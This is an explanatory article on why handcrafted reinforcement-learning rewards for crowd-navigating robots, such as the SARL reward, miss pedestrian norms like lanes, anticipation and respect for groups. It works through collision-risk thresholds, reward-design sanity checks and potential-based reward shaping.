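# Why handcrafted reward functions fail to encode social norms for robots moving among pedestrians

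## How is a robot taught to cross a crowd, and which norms should it keep?

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with robots that move among people, such as delivery robots on pavements, guides in museums and service robots in airports. Such a robot has to reach its destination without hitting anyone, while moving in a way that the people around it will tolerate. Two of the first were museum guides, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington a year later, which answered thousands of requests for tours. Their software treated visitors as moving obstacles that do not react to a robot. In *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) describe how robots of this kind tend to block people's way or repeatedly move to the same side as a pedestrian who is trying to get past. Later robots predicted each person's movements separately,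 but in a dense crowd the uncertainty could grow until the software found no safe path and the robot stood still.

Many research groups now use reinforcement learning instead, in which a robot learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number at each time step, and engineers mostly write that rule by hand. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, argue that handcrafted rewards leave out broad social norms. They write that a robot trained on one may steer well enough round a single pedestrian but still fail to anticipate the shared movement of a crowd or follow the lane that a group of people is making. They cite no experiment for this claim, which they use to motivate their own method of learning the reward from comparisons. The claim is plausible, but they group together several different pedestrian behaviours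 and assume that the reward determines how the robot behaves.

### The learning loop

Chen and colleagues use a fairly typical set-up for SPLC. Six simulated pedestrians walk inside a circle with a radius of 4 metres. Each first heads for a point on the opposite side and gets a new random destination on arriving, so there is always traffic. The robot has to get through the pedestrians to reach its own goal.

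At every time step, the robot observes each pedestrian's position, velocity and body radius, along with its own state and the distance left to its goal. It cannot observe the pedestrians' destinations or preferred walking speeds, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot then takes an action, here a forward speed and a turning rate. The simulator moves everyone forward by one step, the reward function returns a number, and the loop repeats. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward.

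That total is a discounted sum. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number that is normally a little below 1. Suppose γ works out at 0.9 per second. A reward of 1 that lies ten seconds ahead then counts for about 0.35 today. Successful crossings in the SPLC data took 11.7 seconds on average, so a discount of that size would matter a good deal. It could lead to myopic behaviour, meaning movement that gains a little now and costs the robot or the people around it more a few seconds later.

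Engineers specify how the robot should behave in this training loop almost entirely through the reward. Suppose two policies differ only in that one takes the robot between two friends and the other takes it around them. If no term of the reward registers the difference, both get the same score, and training does not favor the considerate one. But if going between the friends also takes longer or risks a collision, that policy can score lower even though no term refers to friends. Rewarding efficiency therefore produces some good manners, but not all of them.

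### Who plays the pedestrians

Robots learning by trial and error among real people would collide with them, so they do most of their learning in simulation. SPLC learns from a stored record of simulated runs instead of a live simulation. The simulated people need a rule for walking, usually ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011.

ORCA is a geometric rule for avoiding collisions. Each walker has a preferred velocity, normally straight towards its destination. For every neighbour, the rule computes which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, and the smallest change in the pair's relative velocity that would avert it. The walker makes half of that change and assumes the neighbour will make the other half. Each neighbour therefore rules out the velocities on one side of a line, and the walker chooses the remaining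 velocity closest to its preferred one.

Plain ORCA pedestrians are good at avoiding collisions, but they do not walk with friends or take offence at rude behaviour. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) describes one training set-up in which they avoided obstacles and each other but took no account of the robot's path. Another approach drops the simulated humans and trains many robots together on one shared policy. The robots learn to avoid each other efficiently, but this relies on everyone in the crowd behaving as they do, which is unlikely on a shopping street.

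Mavrogiannis and colleagues put the whole task into one formula. They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each agent looks for the path with the lowest value of

c(path) + λ · s(path, predicted paths of the others)

subject to hitting nobody. The first term covers ordinary matters such as time and smoothness, the second covers social considerations, and the weight λ sets how much the second counts against the first. They deliberately leave the social term abstract, because what belongs in it is still a subject of research.

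### Habits and norms

A designer can fill in the social term by watching pedestrians and writing down what they do, but the list will include habits that nobody requires. Most walkers swing their arms, for example, but nobody minds one who keeps his hands in his pockets. Arm-swinging is a regularity, meaning a pattern in what people do, whereas a norm is a pattern that people also expect of each other and resent seeing broken. The designer needs different evidence for each, and probably different weights. A robot that departs from a regularity may get in the way or may do no harm, while one that breaks a norm annoys people even if nobody has to slow down.

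Personal distance is a familiar example of a norm, which differs from a habit in that people object when someone breaks it. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall sorted these distances into four zones: intimate, up to roughly 0.45 metres; personal, up to about 1.2 metres; social, up to about 3.6 metres; and public, beyond that. The limits vary between cultures. The psychologist Robert Sommer, whom Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) quote in *Invisible walls*, looked for such a boundary by walking "until somebody complains".

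By "crowd norms", roboticists usually mean more than personal distance. They often include walking with the flow, leaving room for what people are about to do, and treating a group as a unit. Studies leave little doubt that pedestrians regularly do all three, but the evidence that people expect this of one another is much patchier.

### Walking with the flow

People walking in opposite directions along a street sort themselves into lanes. In 1995, the physicists Helbing and Molnár showed in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* that this can happen without anyone intending it. Their model pulls simulated walkers towards their destinations at preferred speeds averaging 1.34 metres per second, and pushes them away from other people and walls. It can also include attraction to friends or shop windows, but these simulations left that out. Walkers entered at random positions from both ends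 of a walkway 10 metres wide and 50 metres long, and four lanes formed even though the equations contain no rule for lanes. Wider walkways produced more lanes.

Real crowds do the same. Bacik, Bacik and Rogers (2023), in *Lane nucleation in complex active flows*, worked out a mathematical theory of when lanes form and tested it on volunteers crossing an arena. With some arrangements of the entrances and exits, the lanes curved into ellipses, parabolas or hyperbolas, as the theory predicts. The volunteers did not know they were doing this, according to the University of Bath's *Stick to your lane*. When the researchers told them to pass each other on the right, the lanes tilted and people slowed down. This makes a fixed passing rule for robots harder to justify, as does the fact that the favoured side differs between countries.

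A later study from the same team found that lanes hold only while the spread of walking directions stays below about 13 degrees, according to the University of Bath's *The secret behind zebra crossings and why some spiral into chaos*. The experiment included 45 trials in a gymnasium, and Live Science's *Mathematicians solve vexing 'crowd problem'* reports that people in random crowds walked roughly 30% more slowly than people in lanes.

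Lanes can also break up from within. In *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds*, Moussaïd, Guillot and colleagues (2012) put 30, 50 or 60 people into a ring-shaped corridor, sent half of them each way, and ran the exercise 11 times. Lanes formed within about ten seconds, then repeatedly dissolved and re-formed. With 60 people in the ring, a file of walkers had a 95% chance of gaining or losing someone within 7.8 seconds. Differences in walking speed caused this instability. A slow walker leaves a gap in front, and a faster one pulls out to use it, meets the opposite stream head-on a few seconds later, and sets off a chain of dodging. In the accompanying simulations, fast walkers fared worst, and even people who walked at the average speed fared less well as speeds in the crowd became more varied.

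These studies are good evidence that lanes are useful, but hardly any evidence that they are a norm. The walkers in the arena had not noticed the pattern, so they could not have been enforcing it. People may well resent someone who pushes against the flow, but none of these studies measured resentment, and people might simply dislike being bumped. Falling in behind someone saves the robot some dodging, so a reward for arriving early already encourages some lane-following. But the ring experiment suggests that a robot that pulls out to overtake, or dawdles and opens a gap, slows down other people, and that reward does not count their lost time.

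### Leaving room for the next few seconds

Distance is a poor guide to how strongly pedestrians react to each other. Two people walking side by side can ignore each other at half a metre, while two people on a collision course start to swerve from far off. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, looked for a better guide in recorded trajectories: 1,146 from fairly open outdoor places and 354 from dense crowds passing through bottlenecks.

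Their method was to count how often pairs of people turned up at a given separation, and to divide that by how often they would turn up there if they ignored each other. For the second figure they paired people who had not been in the scene at the same time. A low ratio means that pedestrians avoid the situation. Plotted against distance, the ratio depended heavily on how fast the two were approaching. Plotted against time to collision, which is the time they could both carry on as they are before they touch, the curves for all approach speeds fell on top of one another. Borrowing a relation from statistical physics, Karamouzas and colleagues turned the ratio into an "interaction energy" with the form

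E(τ) = (k/τ²) · e^(−τ/τ₀)

Here τ is the time to collision, k fixes the units, and τ₀ is about 3 seconds. Ignoring the exponential cut-off, halving the time to collision makes the avoidance four times as strong. In the recordings, the effect faded at 2.4 seconds outdoors and at 1.4 seconds in the bottlenecks. The proposed explanation is that nearer people screen off those further away.

If that is right, a penalty based on distance alone does not match what bothers people. It penalizes the robot for walking quietly beside someone but not for rushing towards them from 4 metres away.

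But the law is open to dispute. Cristín, Méndez and Campos (2019), in *General scaling in bidirectional flows of self-avoiding agents*, simulated two-way traffic under different interaction rules and found the same scaling every time, 1/τ² in disordered crowds and 1/τ once lanes had formed. They conclude that the curve is a general feature of things that avoid each other in opposing streams and cannot reveal how pedestrians interact. This is hard to reconcile with a check in the 2014 paper, where a simulation with forces based purely on distance failed to reproduce the curve. The objection weakens the formula more than the observations behind it. People do walk close together without reacting, and they do react early to someone coming straight at them.

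An experiment that disrupted anticipation provides better evidence that it matters. Hisashi Murakami and colleagues filmed two groups of students walking towards each other on a campus walkway in Tokyo about 30 feet (9 metres) long. Each group had 27 students, according to the news report *Experiments show distracted pedestrians can slow people behind them* (2021). Normally the groups formed lanes almost at once and passed each other. The researchers then had three of the students do simple sums on a phone as they walked. Greenwood (2021) reports in *If you look at your phone while walking, you’re an agent of chaos* that nothing changed when the three were at the back of their group. When they were at the front, the whole group slowed sharply and lanes took longer to form. The phone users lurched sideways or dodged late, and people without phones also did so more than before. Murakami's team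 suggests that people use a walker's gaze to predict where that person will go next, and that they lose this information when the walker's head is lowered.

A robot is in a similar position to the student with the phone, since most robots have no gaze for anyone to read. Pedestrians have to judge where it is going from its path. A robot that changes course late and abruptly can avoid every collision and still disrupt how everyone near it walks.

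The phone experiment was not designed to test whether people feel entitled to such consideration. *Waiting and walking with strangers*, an experiment on people leaving a place together, comes a little closer. In its video analysis, participants estimated where others were heading and whether they might speed up, and they sometimes walked slower because it seemed polite. But this politeness was about other people's personal space, so it was still Hall's norm, combined with some anticipation of how others would move.

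### Treating a group as a group

Most models of crowds, ORCA included, simulate people walking alone, but most crowds contain many groups. For *The Walking Behaviour of Pedestrian Social Groups*, Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010) filmed and tracked 1,098 people in a public square in Toulouse on a working afternoon and 3,461 on a busy shopping walkway on a Saturday. They counted people who were visibly together, talking, laughing or gesturing, as a group. In the square 55% of pedestrians belonged to a group, and on the walkway 70% did. *Intrinsic group behaviour II* cites figures as high as 85%, depending on the place and the time of day.

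Groups of pedestrians walk in formations that change with crowding. Where there was space, members walked side by side, about 0.8 metres apart. On the crowded walkway, pairs closed up to 0.54 metres, while groups of three formed a V and groups of four a U, with the middle members further back. A wedge with its point in front would get through a crowd more easily. Moussaïd and colleagues attribute the V to conversation, because it lets all the members see one another. In their simulations, walkers who tried only to stay together formed the wedge. When the simulation included a wish to talk, the V returned and walking speed dropped by 17% on average, so people evidently give up some speed to keep a conversation going.

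At these distances, few robots would fit between two friends without touching them. The more likely offence is heading for the gap and making the friends move apart. A reward function that treats them as two separate bodies measures only how close the robot came to each.

For groups, four field experiments by Terwilliger and colleagues also provide evidence that goes beyond habit. The researchers stationed pairs of actors on busy campus paths and recorded whether pedestrians, 4,911 in all, walked between them or round them. When the actors looked at each other rather than at their phones, the odds that a passer-by would cut between them fell to about 1/3. When they stood 5 feet apart rather than 10, the odds fell to about 1/17. When they stood 10 feet apart and face to face, the odds were about 1/62 of what they were on the empty path.

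In one experiment, 99 students who thought they were taking part in a memory test had to return through an outdoor hallway. Some found two actors facing each other across the entrance, 5 feet apart, while others found two chairs in the same positions or an empty entrance. All 48 students who met chairs or an empty entrance walked straight through, but only 6 of the 51 who met the actors did. The gap between the chairs was the same size as the gap between the actors, so lack of room does not explain the detours. Dislike of being looked at does not explain them either, because in another experiment people were about as reluctant to pass between a reader and an information sign as between two people looking at each other.

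This is the best evidence of a norm for any of the three patterns, but it has gaps. It shows that passers-by treat a conversation as something they ought not to interrupt, and that they will go out of their way to avoid doing so. It does not show how people feel when someone barges through their conversation, because the people talking were actors. The experiments also tested only standing pairs, though it is natural to extend the result to friends strolling along a shopping street. Terwilliger and colleagues do cite earlier work, such as Margaret Gilbert's philosophical account of walking together as a joint commitment with rights and obligations, but those obligations concern what companions owe each other more than what a stranger owes them.

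Pedestrians also had nearly three times the odds of breaking the norm and cutting between two people if someone else had done so in the previous five seconds, even after adjusting for how crowded the path was. One December afternoon, 46 people walked in a stream past two actors who stood 10 feet apart, staring at each other in silence. The first 22 went around them. Then three people together walked between them, and two seconds later others began to follow, twelve in all.

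## What do the standard reward functions pay for?

A typical reward function gives a robot no reason to walk around the two actors. The robot's score depends on whether it arrives, how soon, whether it hits anyone and how close it comes to the nearest person. Researchers vary the numbers and often add a term or two, but the core has changed little since *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) introduced SARL. This navigation method uses a neural network to estimate how much each pedestrian matters to the robot's next move. Its reward function came from two earlier methods, CADRL and SA-CADRL.

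### The SARL reward

At each time step, the robot gets one of four numbers:

- −0.25 if it has collided with someone
- −0.1 + d/2 if it has not, but its clearance d from the nearest person is under 0.2 metres
- +1 if it has reached its goal
- 0 in every other case

Clearance here means the smallest gap between the robot's body and the person's since the previous step. The penalty for closeness therefore shrinks from 0.1 per step at contact to zero at 0.2 metres. Hall's intimate zone extends to about 0.45 metres, so the robot can pass a stranger at less than half that distance without penalty.

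None of the four rewards depends on speed, and the robot hurries only because later rewards are discounted. Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 per second for a robot that prefers to move at 1 metre per second. At the start of the trip, arriving after 10 seconds is therefore worth 0.349, and arriving after 12 seconds is worth 0.282.

A robot that hits someone loses more than the 0.25 penalty, because the collision also ends the run before the robot can earn the reward for arriving. Halfway through a ten-second trip, that future reward is worth 0.59. Most of the incentive not to hit people therefore comes from the reward for arriving.

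The reward for reaching the goal mostly determined SARL's test scores. Chen and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulated crossings. In one set, the pedestrians could not see the robot, and the researchers switched off the penalty for closeness. The fullest version of SARL never collided, so its average score of 0.342 depended only on how fast it arrived, and it took 10.46 seconds on average. In the other set, the pedestrians reacted to the robot and the penalty was on. The robot spent 3% of its time within 0.2 metres of someone, took 10.59 seconds and scored 0.334.

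### The same reward in 2025 and 2026

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) keeps every number in the SARL reward and adds a term for smoother curves. In the evaluation, the robot is counted as causing discomfort whenever it comes within 0.5 metres of a person. Passing someone at 0.3 metres therefore counts as discomfort in the evaluation, even though the robot received no penalty for it in training.

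Other recent versions change the values and add terms. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) doubles the penalty for hitting a person, keeps the 0.2-metre threshold, and adds small terms for progress and gentle turning. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses larger values throughout, raises the threshold to 0.25 metres, and adds a small penalty for every time step.

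The threshold in *NavIsaacLab* (2026) is much larger, at 0.9 metres. But it applies to the nearest pedestrian or obstacle, whichever is closer, so the robot loses as much reward for moving half a metre from a wall as for moving that close to a person. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) avoids this by giving each type of entity its own discomfort distance and penalty.

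Some researchers keep the reward simple on purpose. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, a June 2026 paper, argues that rewards based on patterns of human-robot interaction need careful tuning by hand. Its robot instead gets a richer description of the scene that encodes what people intend to do, so the designers see no need for finely tuned social terms. This is a reasonable way to improve the robot's predictions about people, but what it does with them still depends on its reward. If the robot can tell that a woman is about to step towards a shop window, it can stay out of her way or get through the gap before she closes it, and a reward for arriving early will often favour going through the gap.

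### Which other terms do designers use?

Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, survey more than 100 works that apply deep reinforcement learning to the problem. They report that every work they cover rewards the robot for reaching its goal and penalises it for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. The table lists the main less common terms they describe, with the number of works they cite as examples of each.

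| Term | What the robot gains or loses reward for | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | Reaching the goal | All |
| Collision penalty | Hitting a person or an object | All |
| Discomfort penalty | Coming closer to a person than a set distance | All |
| Progress reward | Getting closer to the goal | 8 |
| Zone penalty | Entering a marked area, such as a circle or sector around a person | 8 |
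| Efficiency reward | Taking a short or quick route | 8 |
| Direction and angle terms | Moving along smooth path angles | 7 |
| Time penalty | Taking longer than a time limit | 4 |
| Step reward | Continuing to act towards the goal | 4 |
| Group terms | Intruding on a group or breaking it up, or helping it stay together | 3 |
| Flow penalty | Moving against the stream of pedestrians | 1 |
| Interaction penalty | Crossing the space between people who are interacting | 1 |

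The counts are only a rough guide, because Kabir and Mysorewala cite examples and do not claim to list every work that uses a term. The "all" is also partly a matter of definition, since they hold that navigation without those three terms would not be socially aware. Even so, the imbalance is large. They cite eight works that reward progress and another eight that reward an efficient route, but only one that penalises walking against the flow and one that penalises crossing the space between people who are interacting.

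### Two companions and a gap

The SARL reward and most rewards derived from it account for social behavior only through the robot's distance to the nearest person. The penalty for passing one pedestrian is the same as for passing between five if the nearest person is equally close. It also does not depend on whether that person is standing or walking, or who is with them.

Suppose two companions are strolling ahead of the robot at half its speed, with 1.1 metres between their bodies. The robot is 0.6 metres wide in *RelationalGraphLearning*, code that SARL's first author later released with a newer method and that includes SARL. It can therefore pass between the two with 0.25 metres to spare on each side, which is above the threshold, so it receives no penalty. If it goes straight through, it reaches its goal in 10 seconds and earns 0.349. If going around takes 2 seconds longer, it earns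 only 0.282, so the reward function favours splitting the pair.

The 2-second detour is an assumption, but even a detour of a tenth of a second would earn less reward than splitting the pair, because splitting them carries no penalty. Friends walking together usually keep closer than the pair in this example, so it fits people strolling in an open square, or standing and talking, better than a couple on a narrow pavement. A robot could also pass without penalty between the actors who stood 10 feet (3 metres) apart in the field experiments.

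If the gap narrows to 0.8 metres, the robot still fits, but with only 0.1 metres on each side, and it spends about a second and a half within 0.2 metres of the companions. With quarter-second time steps, the penalties add up to about 0.25. If this happens halfway through the trip, discounting reduces them to about 0.15. Going through is then worth 0.20 and going around is still worth 0.28, so the robot takes the detour.

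The robot has responded to the width of the gap rather than the companionship of the two people, even though it would look as though it had learned some manners. Two strangers walking side by side would produce exactly the same scores. The students in the hallway experiment, by contrast, were responding to the people themselves.

SARL's network may well have enough information to recognise companions. It receives everyone's position and velocity, and the fullest version adds a small map of each person's neighbours, so its input would show two people moving in step. Chen and colleagues included the map so that SARL would account for how pedestrians affect one another. In the tests with the unseen robot, it cut the average crossing time from 10.55 seconds to 10.46. The network could increase its reward by using this information to save time, but not by using it to keep companions together.

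The printed formula sets the penalty per step, but the function in *RelationalGraphLearning* also multiplies it by the length of the step, a quarter of a second. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* prints the formula with that factor included. The factor makes the penalty a quarter as large, so the total penalty for squeezing through the 0.8-metre gap is less than 0.04, and splitting the pair again earns more reward than going around them. The robot would accept a detour of about five seconds to avoid that gap under the printed formula but only about one second under the code, so a reader who had only the paper would predict the wrong behaviour.

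### Checking a reward without training a robot

Calculations like these need no simulator. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight "sanity checks" that anyone can run on a reward function before a robot learns from it. The checks were designed for self-driving cars, but most also apply to robots on footpaths.

A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault. Its designers may have rewarded a way of behaving instead of an outcome, without making sure that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The function may rank two trips in the opposite order from people, or lead the robot to take more risk than people would accept. Or it may contain a loophole, such as a reward that a robot can collect repeatedly by going in circles.

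The other four checks only give warnings. They flag a reward that leaves out something people care about, two terms that count the same outcome twice, a reward that the designers adjusted until the trained robot looked right, and a publication that describes the task incompletely. SARL's missing factor of a quarter is the kind of problem the last check is meant to catch.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. One test compared a car that stays parked with a car that sets off and crashes halfway. People would clearly prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that the researchers could score gave the crash a higher value. All eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by trial and error.

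The SARL reward passes the parked-car test, since standing still earns 0 and a collision earns -0.25. But it arguably ranks two of the robots in the paper's own results in the wrong order. In the tests with pedestrians who reacted to the robot, a robot steered by ORCA, with an extra safety margin, reached its goal in 99% of runs. It never hit anyone or came within 0.2 metres of a person, which Chen and colleagues note is by design. The older method CADRL reached the goal in 94% of runs, collided in 3%, and spent 10% of its time within 0.2 metres of someone. CADRL still scored higher, 0.291 against 0.284, because it took 10.82 seconds on average and ORCA took 12.29. Chen and colleagues attribute ORCA's low score to short-sighted and conservative behaviour, but it is hard to imagine pedestrians preferring to share a pavement with CADRL.

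### How much risk does the reward accept?

The third check puts a number on this sort of trade. Take a safe option, such as standing still, and a gamble that ends in either success or a collision. Then find the probability of success p at which the two are worth the same:

value of standing still = p · value of success + (1 − p) · value of a collision

Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If the gamble is any riskier, the robot does better to stay where it is.

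Ignoring the discount and any penalty for closeness, SARL gives 1 for success, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for standing still. Crossing and standing still have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.2, so an attempt to cross beats standing still as long as the risk of a collision is below 80%. Only the ratio of the success reward to the collision penalty matters, so +10 and −10 give the same threshold as +20 and −20. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published reward values, and none of the papers reports them.

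| Reward function | Arrival | Collision | Risk at which trying is no better than standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, also used by Zhou and colleagues | +1 | −0.25 | 80% |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* | +1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| *NavIsaacLab* | +20 | −20 | 50% |
| H2INT | +10 | −20 | 33% |

Knox and colleagues convert such figures into distance travelled per collision. By this measure, SARL's reward would allow a robot to hit someone every 6 metres on its 8-metre crossing. Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the team estimates drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

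A delivery robot that bumps into a shin at walking pace does far less harm than a car crash, so a sensible limit for it could be looser than for a car. The figures also leave out the discount and any progress reward. Including the discount lowers SARL's limit from 80% to about 70%, assuming the collision happens five seconds into a ten-second trip. A progress reward usually raises the limit. On a 10-metre trip, H2INT's robot has collected enough progress reward by the halfway point to cancel the whole collision penalty.

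These numbers also don't predict how often a trained robot will hit people. SARL collided in at most 1% of its test runs because it could nearly always find a quick, collision-free path. The limit matters when no such path exists, as in a crowd denser than the one it trained in.

The same method applies to the choice between a quick route and a safer one, which robots face far more often than a choice between taking a risk and standing still. For the same ten-second trip, suppose the direct route carries some risk of a collision halfway and a safe route takes 12 seconds. Under the SARL reward, the direct route is the better choice up to a collision risk of about 13%, so the robot would accept roughly a one-in-eight chance of running into somebody to save two seconds. Although this is again a calculation from the published numbers, the designers seem to have specified this tradeoff, which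 they surely didn't want.

Raising the collision penalty is an obvious remedy. The main objection, which Knox and colleagues discuss, is that a robot crashes so often when it begins learning that a heavy penalty would teach it never to move. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper level as the policy improves, or starting the robot with a good policy.

No collision penalty would make the robot go around the companions who are 1.1 metres apart, because it can pass between them without touching either. A longer discomfort distance might, but it would also steer the robot away from gaps between strangers, which pedestrians walk through all the time. No term in the reward depends on whether two people are together, a fault that Knox and colleagues call a missing attribute.

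## Why does the robot act short-sightedly, and is the reward to blame?

A robot can keep its distance from everyone at each moment and still run into problems a few seconds later. It may hold its course towards an oncoming pedestrian and swerve at the last moment, or enter a gap that two people are about to close. It may push into an oncoming stream of pedestrians because its goal lies straight ahead, then lose more time dodging them than a detour would have taken. It may also stop in a crowd that people are walking through easily.

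Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) saw some of this short-sightedness in simulated crowds of up to 20 people (*Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*). A robot trained with an earlier method, DS-RNN, steered into a cluster of pedestrians instead of around it and collided. Over all its tests in the harder of two crowds, it spent 24% of its time in places that somebody would occupy within the next five time steps.

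The paper that introduced SPLC attributes such short-sighted behaviour to handcrafted rewards. But in the same tests, a robot steered by ORCA, which has no reward function, spent 20% of its time in people's way and reached its goal in only 69% of runs. So a robot can be short-sighted without a reward function, and when it has one, the reward may be only part of the cause.

### How a robot freezes

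The standstill has the best-developed explanation. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described it as the freezing robot problem. The paper is about planners, programs that compute a new path at every moment instead of learning a policy.

Such a planner first forecasts where each person will go. A simple forecast assumes that people keep their current velocity. Because they also turn and change speed, the area where a person might be grows with every second of the forecast. The planner then looks for a short path to the goal that avoids all these areas. With three people in a room, it will usually find one. As more people enter, their areas cover more of the floor, and the best remaining path gets longer or riskier. Eventually the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a long evasive manoeuvre.

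Several research groups worked on better forecasts of where pedestrians will walk, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that these only postpone the problem. If a row of people were coming towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner knew their exact paths, it would find no gap and would have to send the robot round them or stop it. Yet the same people would move apart for a person walking towards them. The planner's forecast describes how people would walk if the robot weren't there, and leaves out how they would react to it.

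A planner therefore has to forecast how people will respond. It could assume that everyone will give way whatever the robot does, but Trautman rejects this because it would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. His model treats the robot as one more walker and scores whole combinations of paths:

plausibility of a combination ∝ (product of each walker's own plausibility) × (product of 1 − α · e^(−d²/2h²) over all pairs and moments)

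Here d is the distance between two walkers at a given moment, h sets how much room they tend to leave each other, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this effect counts. The factor is close to 1 when the walkers are far apart and falls towards 1 − α as they meet. In the most plausible combination of paths, everyone usually bends their path a little. The robot takes the first step of its path, observes what people did, and recomputes everything. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the new observations soon outweigh the assumption that people cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

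Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using a Caltech cafeteria during lunch. Their robot had to cross 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, and had a sun hat on so that people would notice it. The team completed 488 runs with several planners and with human drivers. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision.

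The planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. It often crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and a simpler version without the detailed model of where diners were heading was unsafe in 28%. Expecting cooperation therefore seems to have mattered more than forecasting individuals well. A more cautious planner drove straight ahead whenever the way was clear. It was never unsafe, but it made no headway in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

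The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the diners behaved, though this applied to every planner. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners that kept moving failed consistently. Still, the threefold difference is large, and it came from changing what the planner assumed about people, without adding a reward term for good manners.

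### Does a progress reward cause myopia?

In reinforcement learning, another possible cause of short-sighted behavior is the progress reward. Many designers add one because an untrained robot wanders and seldom reaches the goal, which makes a reward for arriving hard to learn from. If d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it, the robot earns d − d′, usually multiplied by a weight. It loses reward at the same rate for moving away, so the progress reward seems to discourage any detour that begins with a step back.

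Whether it really does depends on a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a step from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

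Over a whole run, with discounting, these terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot started, not on what it did. Every policy gets the same bonus, so the best one stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the theorem's converse, with its qualifications: apart from rescaling the reward, no other bonus of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment.

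For navigation, the natural potential is −d, which rises as the robot gets closer. The shaping term is then d − γd′, and the usual progress reward differs from it by a single factor:

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

The part in the first brackets is harmless. The rest penalises the robot at every step for being far from its goal. With γ = 0.99 and the goal 8 metres away, the penalty is 0.08 per step. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and takes four steps a second can receive a reward of at most 0.25 per step, so the penalty is about a third of that. The penalty shrinks as the robot gets closer to the goal, which favours routes on which it makes progress early.

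Suppose two routes each take 12 seconds. On the first, the robot pushes 4 metres straight ahead, stands for 4 seconds behind people who have closed the gap, and then finishes. On the second, it backs away for 2 seconds and then covers the remaining 10 metres without stopping. Both routes earn the same reward for arriving. But discounting the progress reward in effect penalises the robot at each step for the distance it still has to go, and these penalties add up to 1.6 on the first route and 2.3 on the second. With the weights that Liu and colleagues use, 2 for progress and 10 for arriving, the first route could take about three seconds longer and still score as well as the second.

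So the reward is partly to blame for the robot's short-sightedness, but the fault is easy to fix. Multiplying d′ by γ makes the two routes equal again. Designers may not notice that the γ is missing, because Liu and colleagues call their progress reward "potential-based" but print it without that factor, as do Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*.

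### Where the theorem stops helping

Even with the factor restored, shaping can change which policy is best, because training runs end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The potential therefore has to be zero wherever a run can end. The potential −d is zero at the goal but not after a collision. A robot that hits someone after 4 seconds, with 4 metres still to go, ends up with 3.4 less shaping reward than one that arrives. This difference acts as an extra collision penalty that depends on where the collision happens.

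The designer can restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at collisions too, but the step into a collision then gives the robot a reward equal to the whole remaining distance, 4 in this example. This gives no advantage over the full run, since a robot that arrives collects the same total, but a robot early in training may not have learned that yet.

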